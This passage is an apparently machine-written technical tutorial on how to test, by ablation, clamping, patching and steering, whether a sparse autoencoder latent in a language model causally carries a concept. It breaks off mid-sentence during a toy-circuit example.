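# Testing by intervention whether a sparse-dictionary latent carries a concept

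## Sparse dictionaries, concepts and matched latents

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few pieces from a long list. Researchers call the pieces latents and the list a dictionary. Many latents seem to fire on a particular subject, such as legal text or the names of cities, and researchers name them accordingly. They usually base the name on observation alone, because the latent fires where the concept occurs or points in the concept's direction. Under a stricter standard, a researcher changes the latent and checks that behaviour which depends on the concept changes with it. A latent can meet one standard and fail the other, which matters to an auditor who relies on a latent labelled "deception".

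### From activations to latents

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model holds one vector per token, called the activation, h, which is often thousands of numbers long. The next layer computes an update from h and adds it to h. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable that token is as the next one. If the logit of "Paris" exceeds the logit of "Rome" by 1, the model gives "Paris" about 2.7 times the probability of "Rome".

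The single entries of h are hard to interpret, because one entry often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the subject of a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*: a network can represent more features than its activations have dimensions if each feature gets a direction of its own and the directions overlap a little. An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. It consists of an encoder and a decoder:

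z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder matrix W_enc has one row per latent. The SAE takes the dot product of each row with h, adds the latent's entry in the bias b_enc, and applies σ, a function that sets low values to zero. Some designs zero all negative values, some learn a threshold for each latent, and some keep only the k largest values. The result, z, has one entry per latent, and nearly all are zero. Latent j fires when z_j is above zero.

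The decoder matrix W_dec has one column per latent, the direction d_j. The reconstruction ĥ is the sum of these columns, each multiplied by its z_j, plus the constant b_dec. Whatever the sum misses is the reconstruction error:

e = h − ĥ

The error e can be large. Shi and colleagues cite dictionaries for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% in e.

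Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁ in the basic version that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) give in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for SAEs. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second, weighted by λ, penalises activity in z. Researchers usually fix the length of every decoder column at 1. Otherwise, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, training could shrink the entries of z and lengthen the columns to compensate, which would lower the penalty without making z sparser.

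Neither term in the training loss includes human concepts or the model's output. If latents line up with concepts, they do so because this happens to be one way of rebuilding h with few active latents, and there are others. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dictionary of unlimited size could in theory rebuild every activation perfectly with one active latent at a time and still give no insight into the model.

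The SAE is also separate from the model, which computes and uses h without it. Since h = ĥ + e exactly, a researcher can write the activation as the latents' contributions plus the error, change one latent's contribution (by removing it, fixing its value or adding more of the latent's direction) and pass the result to the next layer. If the researcher changes nothing, the model's output stays the same.

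### When a latent fires and what it writes

Suppose a latent fires on 95 of 100 texts about France and on 3 of 100 texts about other things. Those counts describe the encoder, which determines when the latent fires, but contain no information about d_j, the direction the latent writes into the reconstruction when it fires.

In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) define a latent as this pair, a firing pattern and a direction. They prove that the similarity of two latents in one respect places no limit on their similarity in the other, even when the reconstruction is exact. For example, one can replace the France latent with two latents that share its decoder column, one firing only on French history and the other on everything else that set off the original. The reconstruction does not change, but the two latents never fire together despite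 having identical directions. One can instead keep the firing pattern and split the column into two perpendicular parts, one for each new latent. The two latents then always fire together but write unrelated directions.

Ordinary training can also make a latent's encoder detect something different from what its decoder writes. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations from four known features, each with its own direction in a 50-dimensional space, and trained an SAE with four latents on them. When the features occurred independently, each latent learned to detect one feature and write its direction. The researchers then changed the data so that feature 1 occurred only together with feature 0. Latent 0 still wrote the direction of feature 0, but it no longer fired when feature 1 was present. Latent 1 fired instead and wrote both directions.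 This lowered the sparsity penalty without worsening the reconstruction, because the two features together now needed only one active latent instead of two. A researcher who looked only at the decoder would have concluded that latent 0 matched feature 0 perfectly.

### Pairing latents with a list of concepts

A matched latent is the latent that a scoring rule pairs with a named concept. The researcher usually starts from a list of concepts and, for each one, a set of texts with the concept and a set without it.

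The simplest rule scores the latent as a classifier that labels a text as having the concept whenever it fires. Precision is the share of its firings that fall on texts with the concept. Recall is the share of texts with the concept on which it fires. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), and is high only when both are high. The France latent has a precision of 95/98, or 0.97, a recall of 0.95 and an F1 of 0.96. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) computes F1 for every latent in an image model's dictionary and pairs each concept with the latent that scores highest. Karvonen and colleagues find the latent whose average activation differs most between the two sets of texts, then train a small classifier on that latent alone and report its accuracy.

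Such scores also depend on how common the concept is in the texts and on the size of the dictionary. If only 1 text in 100 were about France, the same firing rates would produce about three false alarms for every hit, and precision would drop from 0.97 to 0.24. A larger dictionary has more candidates, so the best one scores higher by luck. Klotz and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score that an untrained SAE reaches under the same rule.

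A rule based on geometry needs a direction for the concept, which can come from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations with known labels. The probe learns a vector w and a constant b, and predicts that the concept is present in an activation h when w·h + b is above zero. The rule then picks the latent whose direction has the highest cosine similarity to w. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Chanin and colleagues trained 26 probes for the first letter of a token and compared them with the encoder rows of SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. For each letter, one latent, or at most a couple, had a clearly higher cosine similarity to the probe than the rest.

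Other researchers compare the decoder columns instead, which tests what the latent writes rather than what it detects. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, describes a common version in which a concept counts as recovered if some decoder column reaches a cosine of 0.90 with its direction, ignoring the sign, so even a column that points exactly away from the concept passes. Bal objects that this practice conflates two empirical claims, one about decoder geometry and one about when the encoder activates the latent. The probe shows only that a linear classifier can extract the concept from the activation, not that the model does so.

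Latents are most often matched to concepts through text labels written by a language model. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the model ten documents that activate the latent, with the relevant tokens marked, and ten that do not, and asks it to describe what activates the latent. To grade a label, Karvonen and colleagues have a language model use it to predict which of a new set of sequences will activate the latent.

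Labels can overstate what a latent responds to. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, selected latents that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described meaning rather than spelling or language. Those latents missed the same sentence in Serbian up to four times as often as they missed an English rewording, and nothing in their labels indicated this. A label can also look convincing when there is little to describe. Shi and colleagues recount an experiment on the language model BERT in which human annotators looked for a pattern in the sentences that scored highest along a given direction. They found one for 80% of the model's own coordinates and 82% of random directions, compared with 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences. Plausible descriptions are therefore easy to find, and the accuracy of a description's predictions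 on new text is better evidence than its plausibility.

All these rules are meant to find one latent per concept, but a dictionary does not always have one. In feature splitting, a concept that one latent covers in a smaller dictionary is spread over several narrower latents in a larger one. Chanin and colleagues found an example in Gemma-2-2B, with one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L".

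Feature absorption occurs when a general latent does not fire on some inputs that contain its concept, because a more specific latent fires there and writes the general latent's direction along with its own. In the same model, a latent for "starts with S" had an F1 of 0.81 but did not fire on the token "short", where a latent for that word fired instead.

### What a good match leaves open

The France latent would satisfy most people who use these rules, and its F1 of 0.96 may be enough for sorting texts by subject. But if the model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", the F1 score doesn't show whether that answer depends on what the latent writes.

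The counts cannot settle this, and a little calculus shows what is missing. Let F stand for the rest of the model, from the activation h to the logits, and let J be the matrix of F's derivatives at h. The latent contributes z_j d_j to the reconstruction. Taking that contribution out of h changes the logits by approximately

−z_j J d_j

provided the contribution is small. Suvorikova and colleagues use this approximation to compare the effects of latents on outputs. Firing accuracy is evidence about z_j, and cosine similarity is evidence about d_j. J belongs to the later layers of the model, and neither measurement involves it. If J d_j is close to zero, the latent may fire on every text about France and point exactly along the probe's direction, and the logits will hardly move when somebody takes it away.

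The same counts of 95 and 3 could arise in several ways. Later layers may use the latent's direction to produce "Paris". They may instead get the country from other latents, or from the part of h that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Or the latent may not track France at all. It could respond to French surnames or accented letters, which are common in texts about France and rare in the other hundred. Klotz and colleagues give the same warning about images, where a latent may respond to the background or to an object that often appears with the listed one. If the model also answers questions about France correctly on the five texts the latent missed, something other than this latent must supply the information there, and it could do the same on the other 95.

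Shi and colleagues make the same distinction in their comparison of evaluation methods. A classifier on a few latents measures whether a named concept can be read from them, and a label's score measures whether a description predicts firing, but neither measures whether the model uses the concept. Barez and colleagues add that a latent may have a single clear meaning and help reconstruct the activation well without being a unit that matters causally. More texts about France would make the estimate of 95% more precise but would not reveal J, so a researcher should require other evidence before saying that the dictionary contains the concept.

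## Deciding what a latent must do to count

Someone who says that a latent "carries" French may mean that it fires on French text, or that the model writes French worse without it. Different experiments test these two claims, so the tester has to choose a claim before running anything. Most statements about latents come down to one or more of these four:

- Detection: the latent fires where the concept is present and stays at zero elsewhere.
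- Necessity: removing the latent where the concept is present weakens behaviour that depends on the concept.
- Sufficiency: inserting the latent where the concept is absent produces that behaviour.
- Specificity: the intervention changes behaviour that depends on the concept far more than it changes other behaviour.

Precision, recall and label scores are evidence only that a latent detects a concept. Claims that the latent affects behaviour, such as necessity, need an intervention. "Necessity" is weaker here than in logic, where it would mean that the behaviour never occurs without the latent. A removal test measures the average drop in the behaviour over a set of inputs, and some of those inputs may show no drop.

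An experiment on names shows that a detection score cannot stand in for a removal test, though it covers only one small model and one task. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) tested GPT-2 small, an old 124-million-parameter model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", where the next word should be "Mary". An SAE trained on the activations at the last token had latents that fired much more strongly when one particular name was the right answer. In the unmodified model, the right name's logit was on average 3.73 higher than the wrong name's. Ablating a name's latent reduced this gap by about 0.7, which halves the odds of the right name against the wrong one. Yet with fifteen such latents ablated at once, the model still ranked the right name above the wrong one on 98% of prompts. The latents that fired most selectively for their name also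 tended to have weaker effects (a correlation of −0.56).

### A rule with five blanks

An interventional criterion becomes testable once the tester has filled in five blanks:

Latent ___ carries the concept if, on the inputs ___, the intervention ___ changes the readout ___ by at least ___.

For a removal test with input set X, readout R and threshold τ, the latent passes if

mean over x in X of [R(x) − R′(x)] ≥ τ

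where R(x) is the readout from the unmodified model and R′(x) is the readout with the latent ablated. In an insertion test the two terms swap places, because the readout should rise. For the concept "French language", a tester could fill in the blanks like this:

| Blank | Removal test | Insertion test |
|---|---|---|
| Latent | The latent with the highest F1 for French in one named SAE | The same latent |
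| Input set | 500 French sentences on mixed subjects, each cut off before a common noun | English translations, cut off at the same point |
| Intervention | Set the latent to zero at every token | Clamp the latent at its average value on French text |
| Readout | Logit of the French noun minus logit of the English noun | The same difference |
| Threshold | An average fall of 2 | An average rise of 2 |

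After "Elle a ouvert la" ("She opened the"), for example, the readout is the logit of "porte" minus the logit of "door". A drop of 2 cuts the odds of "porte" against "door" to about a seventh of their previous value. The figure of 2 is illustrative, and another tester could justify a different one.

Testing specificity requires a second run with a readout that ablation should leave unchanged. One option is the lead of "porte" over "fourchette" (fork), since both words are French but only "porte" fits the sentence. If ablation lowers this lead as much as it lowers the lead of "porte" over "door", it has damaged the model's general ability to finish sentences, and the drop in French words is poor evidence that the latent carries French.

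The choice of inputs determines which concept the test is about. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model trained on data in which every man is a doctor and every doctor is a man. A neuron that fires on every doctor in such data also fires on every man, so those sentences cannot show which of the two it responds to. Similarly, a test whose French sentences are all about France cannot separate the language from the country. The tester needs French sentences about Brazil and English ones about Paris.

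Whether a latent passes can depend on the readout and threshold. Munigety's name latents would pass if the test required the logit difference to fall by 0.5, but fail if it required the share of correct answers to fall by five percentage points. Lee and colleagues argue that a falsifiable claim of this sort needs a stable causal unit, predictable effects of the intervention, and clear criteria for success or failure. If the tester chooses the criteria after seeing the results, the latent will usually pass under some combination of them.

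### Properties that a probe can read but the model ignores

Researchers disagree about whether a latent should have to satisfy such a rule before anyone says that a dictionary or the model "contains" the concept. *Position* (2025), a paper in favour of using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, calls a feature interpretable if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept, a definition with no causal condition.

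The case for adding an intervention test comes largely from research on probes, which faced the same problem before SAEs became common. Researchers call a property decodable if a probe can predict it from a model's activations. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) examined whether the model also uses that information. The study covered BERT, a Google language model that predicts a word from the words on both sides of it, and six grammatical or semantic properties of words, such as part of speech.

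Their method was to delete a property from BERT's activations and see whether word prediction got worse. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property and then projected the activations onto the directions that the classifier ignores. If W is the classifier's weight matrix and P the projection, then WPh = 0 for every activation h, so this classifier can no longer tell the cases apart. They trained a new classifier on what was left, projected again, and went on until a classifier did no better than guessing the most common label. Finally they passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. These are some of their results, in percent:

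| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy, unmodified | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

In experiments by Elazar and colleagues, a probe identified phrase boundaries with 83% to 85% accuracy, compared with about 59% for always guessing the most common label. Yet removing the phrase-boundary information did not harm word prediction, while removing part-of-speech information lowered its accuracy by 32 percentage points. Across the six properties tested, they found no significant correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal, although six properties are too few to rule one out.

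Later work has weakened some of these results. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the properties and found that, for two of them, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property. The original method deletes hundreds of directions, so it also destroys a lot of other information. With two more precise methods, removing part of speech lowered word accuracy only from 94.1% to 86.9% or 90.2%, depending on the method. Removing random directions barely lowered it, so the smaller drop is better evidence than the original one.

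Dobrzeniecka and colleagues lacked the data to rerun the phrase-boundary test. The fault they found probably doesn't explain that test's result, because a method that removes too much should exaggerate the damage, and there was none. A bigger reservation is that the method deletes only what a linear classifier can read, so later layers might still recover phrase boundaries in some other form.

### What each kind of evidence supports

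Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the lesson to SAEs and other methods in *Position*, a separate paper about causality in interpretability. They sort evidence by the rungs of computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder: association, intervention and counterfactuals. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. Their main example is refusal, where a model declines a harmful request.

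If activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse, a researcher has found an association. This supports the claim that refusal is decodable from that layer, but arguably not the claim that the model represents refusal there. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher has shown that the intervention affects refusal under the tested conditions. This does not show that they have found the only mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new kinds of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals). A counterfactual claim concerns a single run, such as the claim that a particular change would have made the model refuse a prompt it had complied with.

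Joshi and colleagues place SAE training and automatic labels on the association rung of the causal ladder, and ablation and steering on the intervention rung. They argue that successful steering gives the researcher a way to control the output but does not establish that the model itself uses the direction as a variable for that concept. They reserve "necessity" for counterfactual claims about single inputs, so they would describe the average drop in a removal test as an intervention effect. The gap between interventions and counterfactuals is narrower for neural networks than in medicine, because a tester can rerun the identical prompt with the latent ablated. Joshi and colleagues reply that a counterfactual also requires a model of what stays fixed when the latent changes.

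In an appendix, they wrongly say that amnesic probing found minimal effect on BERT from removing part-of-speech information. The effect was large, and the null result was for phrase boundaries.

Philosophers have reached a similar view by a different route. Information in the technical sense is very common. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, as *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out, without any system using them to stand for it. The usual measure is mutual information, the amount by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X:

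I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H is entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss. For the France latent in the earlier example, whether a text is about France has an entropy of 1 bit, and knowing whether the latent fires removes about 0.76 bits of that uncertainty. Calculating this doesn't involve measuring what the model does next.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, requires that the activations carry information about the property, that the system use this information to perform its task, and that the activations be able to misrepresent the property. An insertion test resembles a deliberate misrepresentation. The tester gives the model an English sentence, sets the French latent to a value it would have if the sentence were French, and checks whether the model continues in French.

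### The case for counting unused information

The objection to requiring a causal effect is that an SAE learns to reconstruct the whole activation, including parts that later layers ignore on the task being tested. If the activation encodes phrase boundaries that the model does not use on this task, a good dictionary may well have a latent for them. That latent would fail a causal test, and we would count the concept as missing even though the dictionary described the activation correctly.

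This could have happened in the BERT experiment. In the results above, BERT could see the word it had to predict, and phrase boundaries hardly help with copying a visible word. Elazar and colleagues also hid the word and deleted phrase boundaries from earlier layers. Word prediction then got worse, most of all when they deleted phrase ends at layer 6, but only slightly when they deleted phrase starts. Someone who had tested only the last layer with visible words might have concluded that BERT did not use phrase boundaries.

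Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, makes the related objection that Harding's criteria tie representation to one task. A map of Toronto should help explain how its owner gets between any two points in the city, not just how they make one particular trip. Yetman still keeps the causal condition, holding that a state represents a feature if it carries exploitable information about the feature and plays a part in the mechanism behind robust behaviour related to it. Without the causal condition, the map would also represent the ink that the printer had in stock, because it carries information about that too. Yetman offers these conditions as sufficient and takes no position on whether they are necessary, so a latent that doesn't meet them might still represent something.

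Both arguments are sound, but they concern different claims. Amnesic probing undermines the inference that a model uses information because a classifier can read it. This doesn't affect the narrower claim that a latent detects phrase boundaries. The objection is that a concept may be present even if an intervention has no effect on a particular task. A test can also fail because other latents supply the same information. But these possibilities don't justify saying that the model uses a latent when no intervention has shown an effect.

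The remaining disagreement is over words such as "contains", "represents" and "encodes". Munigety writes of features that a network "represents but does not read", which makes sense only if a network can represent a feature without using it. Joshi and colleagues use "encodes" inconsistently. Their guide for grading papers ranks it among the strongest claims, on the counterfactual rung, but their checklist for researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association.

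Using that guide, they graded 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that 53.5% used wording that could suggest more than the method supported, or 47.0% if they excused conventional phrases. The estimate is rough because a language model did the initial grading, and seven models that repeated it agreed only moderately on how strong the wording was. Since even careful graders cannot settle what "encodes" asserts, a report on a latent should state its claim in full. For French, it could give the share of French sentences on which the latent fires and how much the French word's lead falls on average when the tester sets the latent to zero, and say that nobody has yet tried an insertion test.

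## Ablating, clamping and steering a latent

To set a latent to zero, a tester runs the model twice on the same input and changes one number in the second run. Clamping and steering work the same way and differ only in the number that goes in. For an input x, the steps are:

1. Run the unmodified model and record the readout R(x).
2. Start a second run and stop at the SAE's layer, where the model holds an activation h for each token.
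3. Encode h to get the latents' values, decode them, and keep the reconstruction error e.
4. Change the chosen latent's value and leave all the others alone.
5. Decode the edited values.
6. Add e back and pass the result to the next layer.
7. Let the model finish, record the new readout R′(x) and compare it with R(x).

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, clamp latents in this way. The decoder computes a weighted sum, so when one weight changes, all the other terms cancel. From here on, let z be the chosen latent's original value, z_new its new value and d its decoder column. The next layer then receives

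h + (z_new − z) d

and each intervention comes down to adding some multiple of d:

| Intervention | New value of the latent | Edit added to h |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-ablation | 0 | −z d |
| Mean-ablation | A reference average, r | (r − z) d |
| Clamping | A chosen value, c | (c − z) d |
| Patching | Its value on another prompt, z′ | (z′ − z) d |
| Steering | z + ε | ε d |

The first four interventions overwrite the latent's value, so the size of the edit depends on how strongly the latent was firing. Steering adds the same vector whether or not the latent fires, and a tester can do it without running the encoder.

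### A worked example

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, h = (3, 1), and the latent has the direction d = (1, 0) and the value z = 2.5. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the readout be a weighted sum of h with weights w = (0.8, −0.2). The unmodified score is then 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 2.2. Zero-ablation subtracts 2.5 from the first number, which leaves (0.5, 1) and a score of 0.2. The last two columns repeat the exercise for the same activation with a latent that does not fire on it:

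| Intervention | Edited h, z = 2.5 | Score | Edited h, z = 0 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | 2.2 | (3, 1) | 2.2 |
| Zero-ablation | (0.5, 1) | 0.2 | (3, 1) | 2.2 |
| Mean-ablation, r = 0.5 | (1, 1) | 0.6 | (3.5, 1) | 2.6 |
| Clamping at 5 | (5.5, 1) | 4.2 | (8, 1) | 6.2 |
| Steering by 1 | (4, 1) | 3.0 | (4, 1) | 3.0 |

An SAE assigns only one value of z to each h, so the two halves of the table cover latents from two different SAEs. These latents have the same decoder direction but different encoders. Feature absorption can produce a latent like the second, which doesn't activate on some inputs that contain its concept.

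Each unit of z adds w·d = 0.8 points to the score in both cases. But on the input where z is 0, a removal test would show no effect because ablation leaves the score at 2.2, while an insertion test that clamps z at 5 would raise the score by 4.0.

Zero-ablation in the first case also leaves 0.5 of the activation along d, which comes from other latents, the decoder's bias or the reconstruction error. A tester could remove this too by projecting d out of h, which gives (0, 1) and a score of −0.2. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) lists this as an untried option called projective steering, and notes that it would affect several correlated latents at once. Projective steering is closer to amnesic probing, which deleted directions from BERT, than to a test of one latent.

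### Keeping or dropping the reconstruction error

Some researchers leave out step 6 and pass the decoded vector to the next layer. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) do this when steering in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, and *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) describes the same design for small models trained on artificial grammars. The second run then differs from the first in both the latent's value and the absence of e.

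Removing e can do disproportionate harm. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter language model. The errors made up only 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, but removing them from the main activation vectors between layers severely disrupted the model.

In the example above, suppose the SAE reconstructs h = (3, 1) as ĥ = (2.6, 0.8), so that e = (0.4, 0.2). Ablating the latent without restoring e gives (0.1, 0.8) and lowers the score from 2.2 to −0.08. The latent accounts for only 2.0 of this 2.28 drop. The other 0.28 comes from leaving out e, and the score would fall by that amount even if the tester ran the SAE without ablating anything.

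We can avoid this mistake by restoring e, as in the procedure above, or by dropping e from both runs, so that the baseline is also a reconstruction. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) drop e from both runs, because a comparison with the original activation would mix the latent's effect with the effect of the reconstruction. This is a good reason not to compare an ablated reconstruction with the original h, but it doesn't count against restoring e, which also keeps the two effects separate.

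With a linear readout, both designs give a fall of exactly 2.0. The later layers of a real model are not linear, so the latent's effect can depend on whether e is present. Restoring e measures the effect in the model people use, while a baseline without e measures it in a somewhat degraded version, so restoring e is better for claims about the model's behaviour.

Restoring the error term e leaves in place any information about the concept that the SAE failed to capture, and later layers might use it. But when Marks and colleagues tested a model on choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, ablating a few well-chosen latents eliminated the model's performance even with every error term still in place.

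### Editing one token or all of them

A latent has a separate value at each token, so the tester must decide which tokens to edit. The tester can safely apply zero-ablation to the whole input, because the edit −z d is zero wherever the latent is inactive. Applied that widely, the other edits would also add a multiple of d at tokens where the latent was inactive.

Studies differ in which token positions they edit. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, edit every position except the first. Jørgensen and Hansen include the first, which in their models is a marker for the start of the text. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, leave both the start marker and the last token of the prompt unedited. The model predicts the next word from the last token, so their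 edits can affect the answer only through attention, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones.

Editing only the last token can miss the latent altogether, though it takes little compute and acts close to the readout. Guo and colleagues studied latents that a statistical test had linked to tasks such as naming a country's capital. For about a third of the latent-task pairs in GPT-2 and two Gemma models, the estimated ablation effect was non-negligible but a predictor reading only the last token put it at roughly zero. Almost all of those latents never fired on the last token, so ablating them there would have changed nothing.

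Inserting a concept at every token may change how the model interprets the prompt. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility in its own experiments, which steered the whole prompt, including the user's question. If a tester clamps a "French" latent throughout an English prompt and the model answers in French, the model may have taken the question to be in French, or the latent may have affected the writing directly. Clamping the latent only on the answer's tokens would help distinguish these explanations.

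The tester can also intervene at a single position and at every position, then compare the results. In an image classifier, where image patches take the place of tokens, *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes suppressing a latent first at the location where it fires most strongly and then at all 49 locations.

### Zero, an average or a value from another prompt

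Zero is the simplest replacement and leaves nothing to tune, so Li (2026) uses it in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*. But Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that there is nothing special about an activation of zero. Zeroing can also push a model far outside its usual range of activations, according to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024).

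These complaints are about zeroing whole model components, which may never output zero in normal use. They apply less to an SAE latent, which is zero on most tokens. Setting the "French" latent to zero gives it the value it has on ordinary English text. The resulting activation may still be unusual, because the rest of it still indicates French.

Mean-ablation replaces the latent's value with its average over a set of texts, which removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant. If the tester averages over French sentences, the latent still contributes a typical French amount at every token, and the test removes only the variation among French sentences. To test the removal of "French", the tester has to average over text without French, or at least over a mixture.

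Mean-ablation can also set the latent to a value it rarely or never takes. Suppose a latent is 5 on one token in ten and 0 on the rest, so that its average is r = 0.5. Mean-ablation lowers the latent by 4.5 on the one token and raises it by 0.5 on the other nine. Marks and colleagues use a separate average for each position in the sentence, which helps when all the sentences follow one template.

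Patching replaces a latent's value with the value it had on another prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend it because the tester can choose what differs between the two prompts. For example, the model should complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching in values from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but keeps the language and the kind of question, while using values from the Italian version of the original prompt changes the language but keeps the landmark.

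The two prompts' tokens need to line up, and the edit is zero wherever the latent has the same value on both. For example, a latent for "famous building" might fire equally on the Colosseum and the Louvre, in which case this pair would not test it.

Another method, resample ablation, patches in values from many other prompts, one at a time, and averages the resulting readouts. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how language models compensate for damage, stresses that this differs from mean-ablation, which averages the values before running the model. If a later layer responds only when the latent exceeds 1, the latent in the example above would never trigger that response under mean-ablation, but would trigger it in about one run in ten under resample ablation.

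Zero is a sensible default replacement value for a latent that is usually inactive, but patching is better when the concept has a natural opposite, as with singular and plural. The report should state which the tester used. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that results depend on the replacement value and the reference texts, and that researchers often state neither.

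### How strong the edit should be

A clamp at 5 may be feeble for one latent and extreme for another, so researchers usually express the strength as a multiple of the highest value the latent reaches on a sample of text. The best-known examples come from Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, who clamped latents of Claude 3 Sonnet on inputs where they had been inactive:

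| What the latent fires on | Clamped at | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Golden Gate Bridge | 10 × maximum | A conversation | The model described itself as the bridge |
| Functions that add numbers | 5 × maximum | Code that multiplies 1 by 2 | The model gave the output as 3 and said the function returns a sum |
| Errors in code | 3 × maximum | Code without errors | The model invented an error message |

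The addition result is the most informative of these because the latent's label predicts one particular wrong answer. If the clamp had only confused the model, we would have no reason to expect 3. However, all three results are single demonstrations, and each used a strength that the latent had not reached in the sampled text.

Other researchers set the strength differently. Arad and colleagues add a multiple of the strongest latent's value on the current input, which keeps the edit in proportion to the activation. But a latent whose own values are always small may then receive a value far above its normal range. Jørgensen and Hansen try 20 strengths from 100 to 575 for each latent, keep the best, and evaluate it on prompts not used to choose it. This tests whether any strength works, which is reasonable for someone who wants to control a model, but it is a weaker test of what the latent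 does by itself.

Setting a latent to five times its maximum does not produce five times the effect of setting it to its maximum. Guo and colleagues compared real steering effects with gradient estimates, which are accurate only if the effect grows in proportion to the edit. At a latent's maximum, the estimates nearly always had the right sign. At five times the maximum, most were wrong by more than half their own size. Very strong edits can also damage the model's output in general. The natural starting point for an insertion test is therefore a value that the latent takes on text with the concept, such as its average there.

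Comparing two edits requires a rule for when they are equally strong, and the choice of rule can change the result. Zhang and colleagues patched groups of latents in Llama-3.1-8B to make it switch between "is" and "are". With the SAE's own values, the patch produced the switch on 175 of 304 inputs. They then patched the same latents with values from a different fitting method. When they scaled this second patch to the same length as the first, it failed on 11 of those 175 inputs and worked on one other. When they scaled it to change the next-word probabilities by the same overall amount as the first, it gave the same result as the first on all 304 inputs.

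Agreement is better under the second rule partly because that rule adjusts each patch using the model's output, which includes the two words the test measures. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat it as a diagnostic. The equal-length rule is safer for testing whether a latent affects the output, since the tester can apply it without seeing the result.

### Negative values

Templeton and colleagues also clamped the code-error latent at −5 times its maximum on code that contained an error. The model predicted the output that the code would have given without the error. This intervention goes further than removing the latent, which would mean setting it to zero.

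But their encoder sets all negative values to zero, so the latent can never be negative. In the worked example, zero-ablation lowers the score from 2.2 to 0.2, while clamping at −5 lowers it to −3.8. The additional drop of 4.0 comes from pushing the activation backwards along d, into a region the latent cannot reach, and not from removing the latent's contribution.

A negative clamp therefore tests the direction d rather than the latent. It can show that later layers respond to movement along d, but a removal test must not set the latent below zero. Encoders with a threshold for each latent, such as those that Jørgensen and Hansen use, also cannot output small positive values. If the threshold were 1, a mean-ablation with r = 0.5 would set the latent to a value it could never take.

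### Why removal and insertion can disagree

The removal and insertion tests disagree partly because they change the latent by different amounts. With a linear readout, removal lowers the score by z(w·d), and insertion into a silent latent raises it by c(w·d). The tester chooses c but not z. Suppose z is 1 on a typical input and the pass mark is 1.5 points. The latent in the worked example then fails the removal test with a fall of 0.8 but passes the insertion test at c = 5 with a rise of 4.0. With a large enough c, almost any latent with w·d above zero would pass the insertion test.

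Setting c to the latent's average value on text with the concept removes this advantage. In a linear model the average fall and the average rise would then be equal, so any remaining difference between them must come from how the later layers respond.

Heimersheim and Nanda show with a toy circuit how this can happen. Suppose that a later layer reads two latents, A and B, and triggers the behaviour according to a simple rule:

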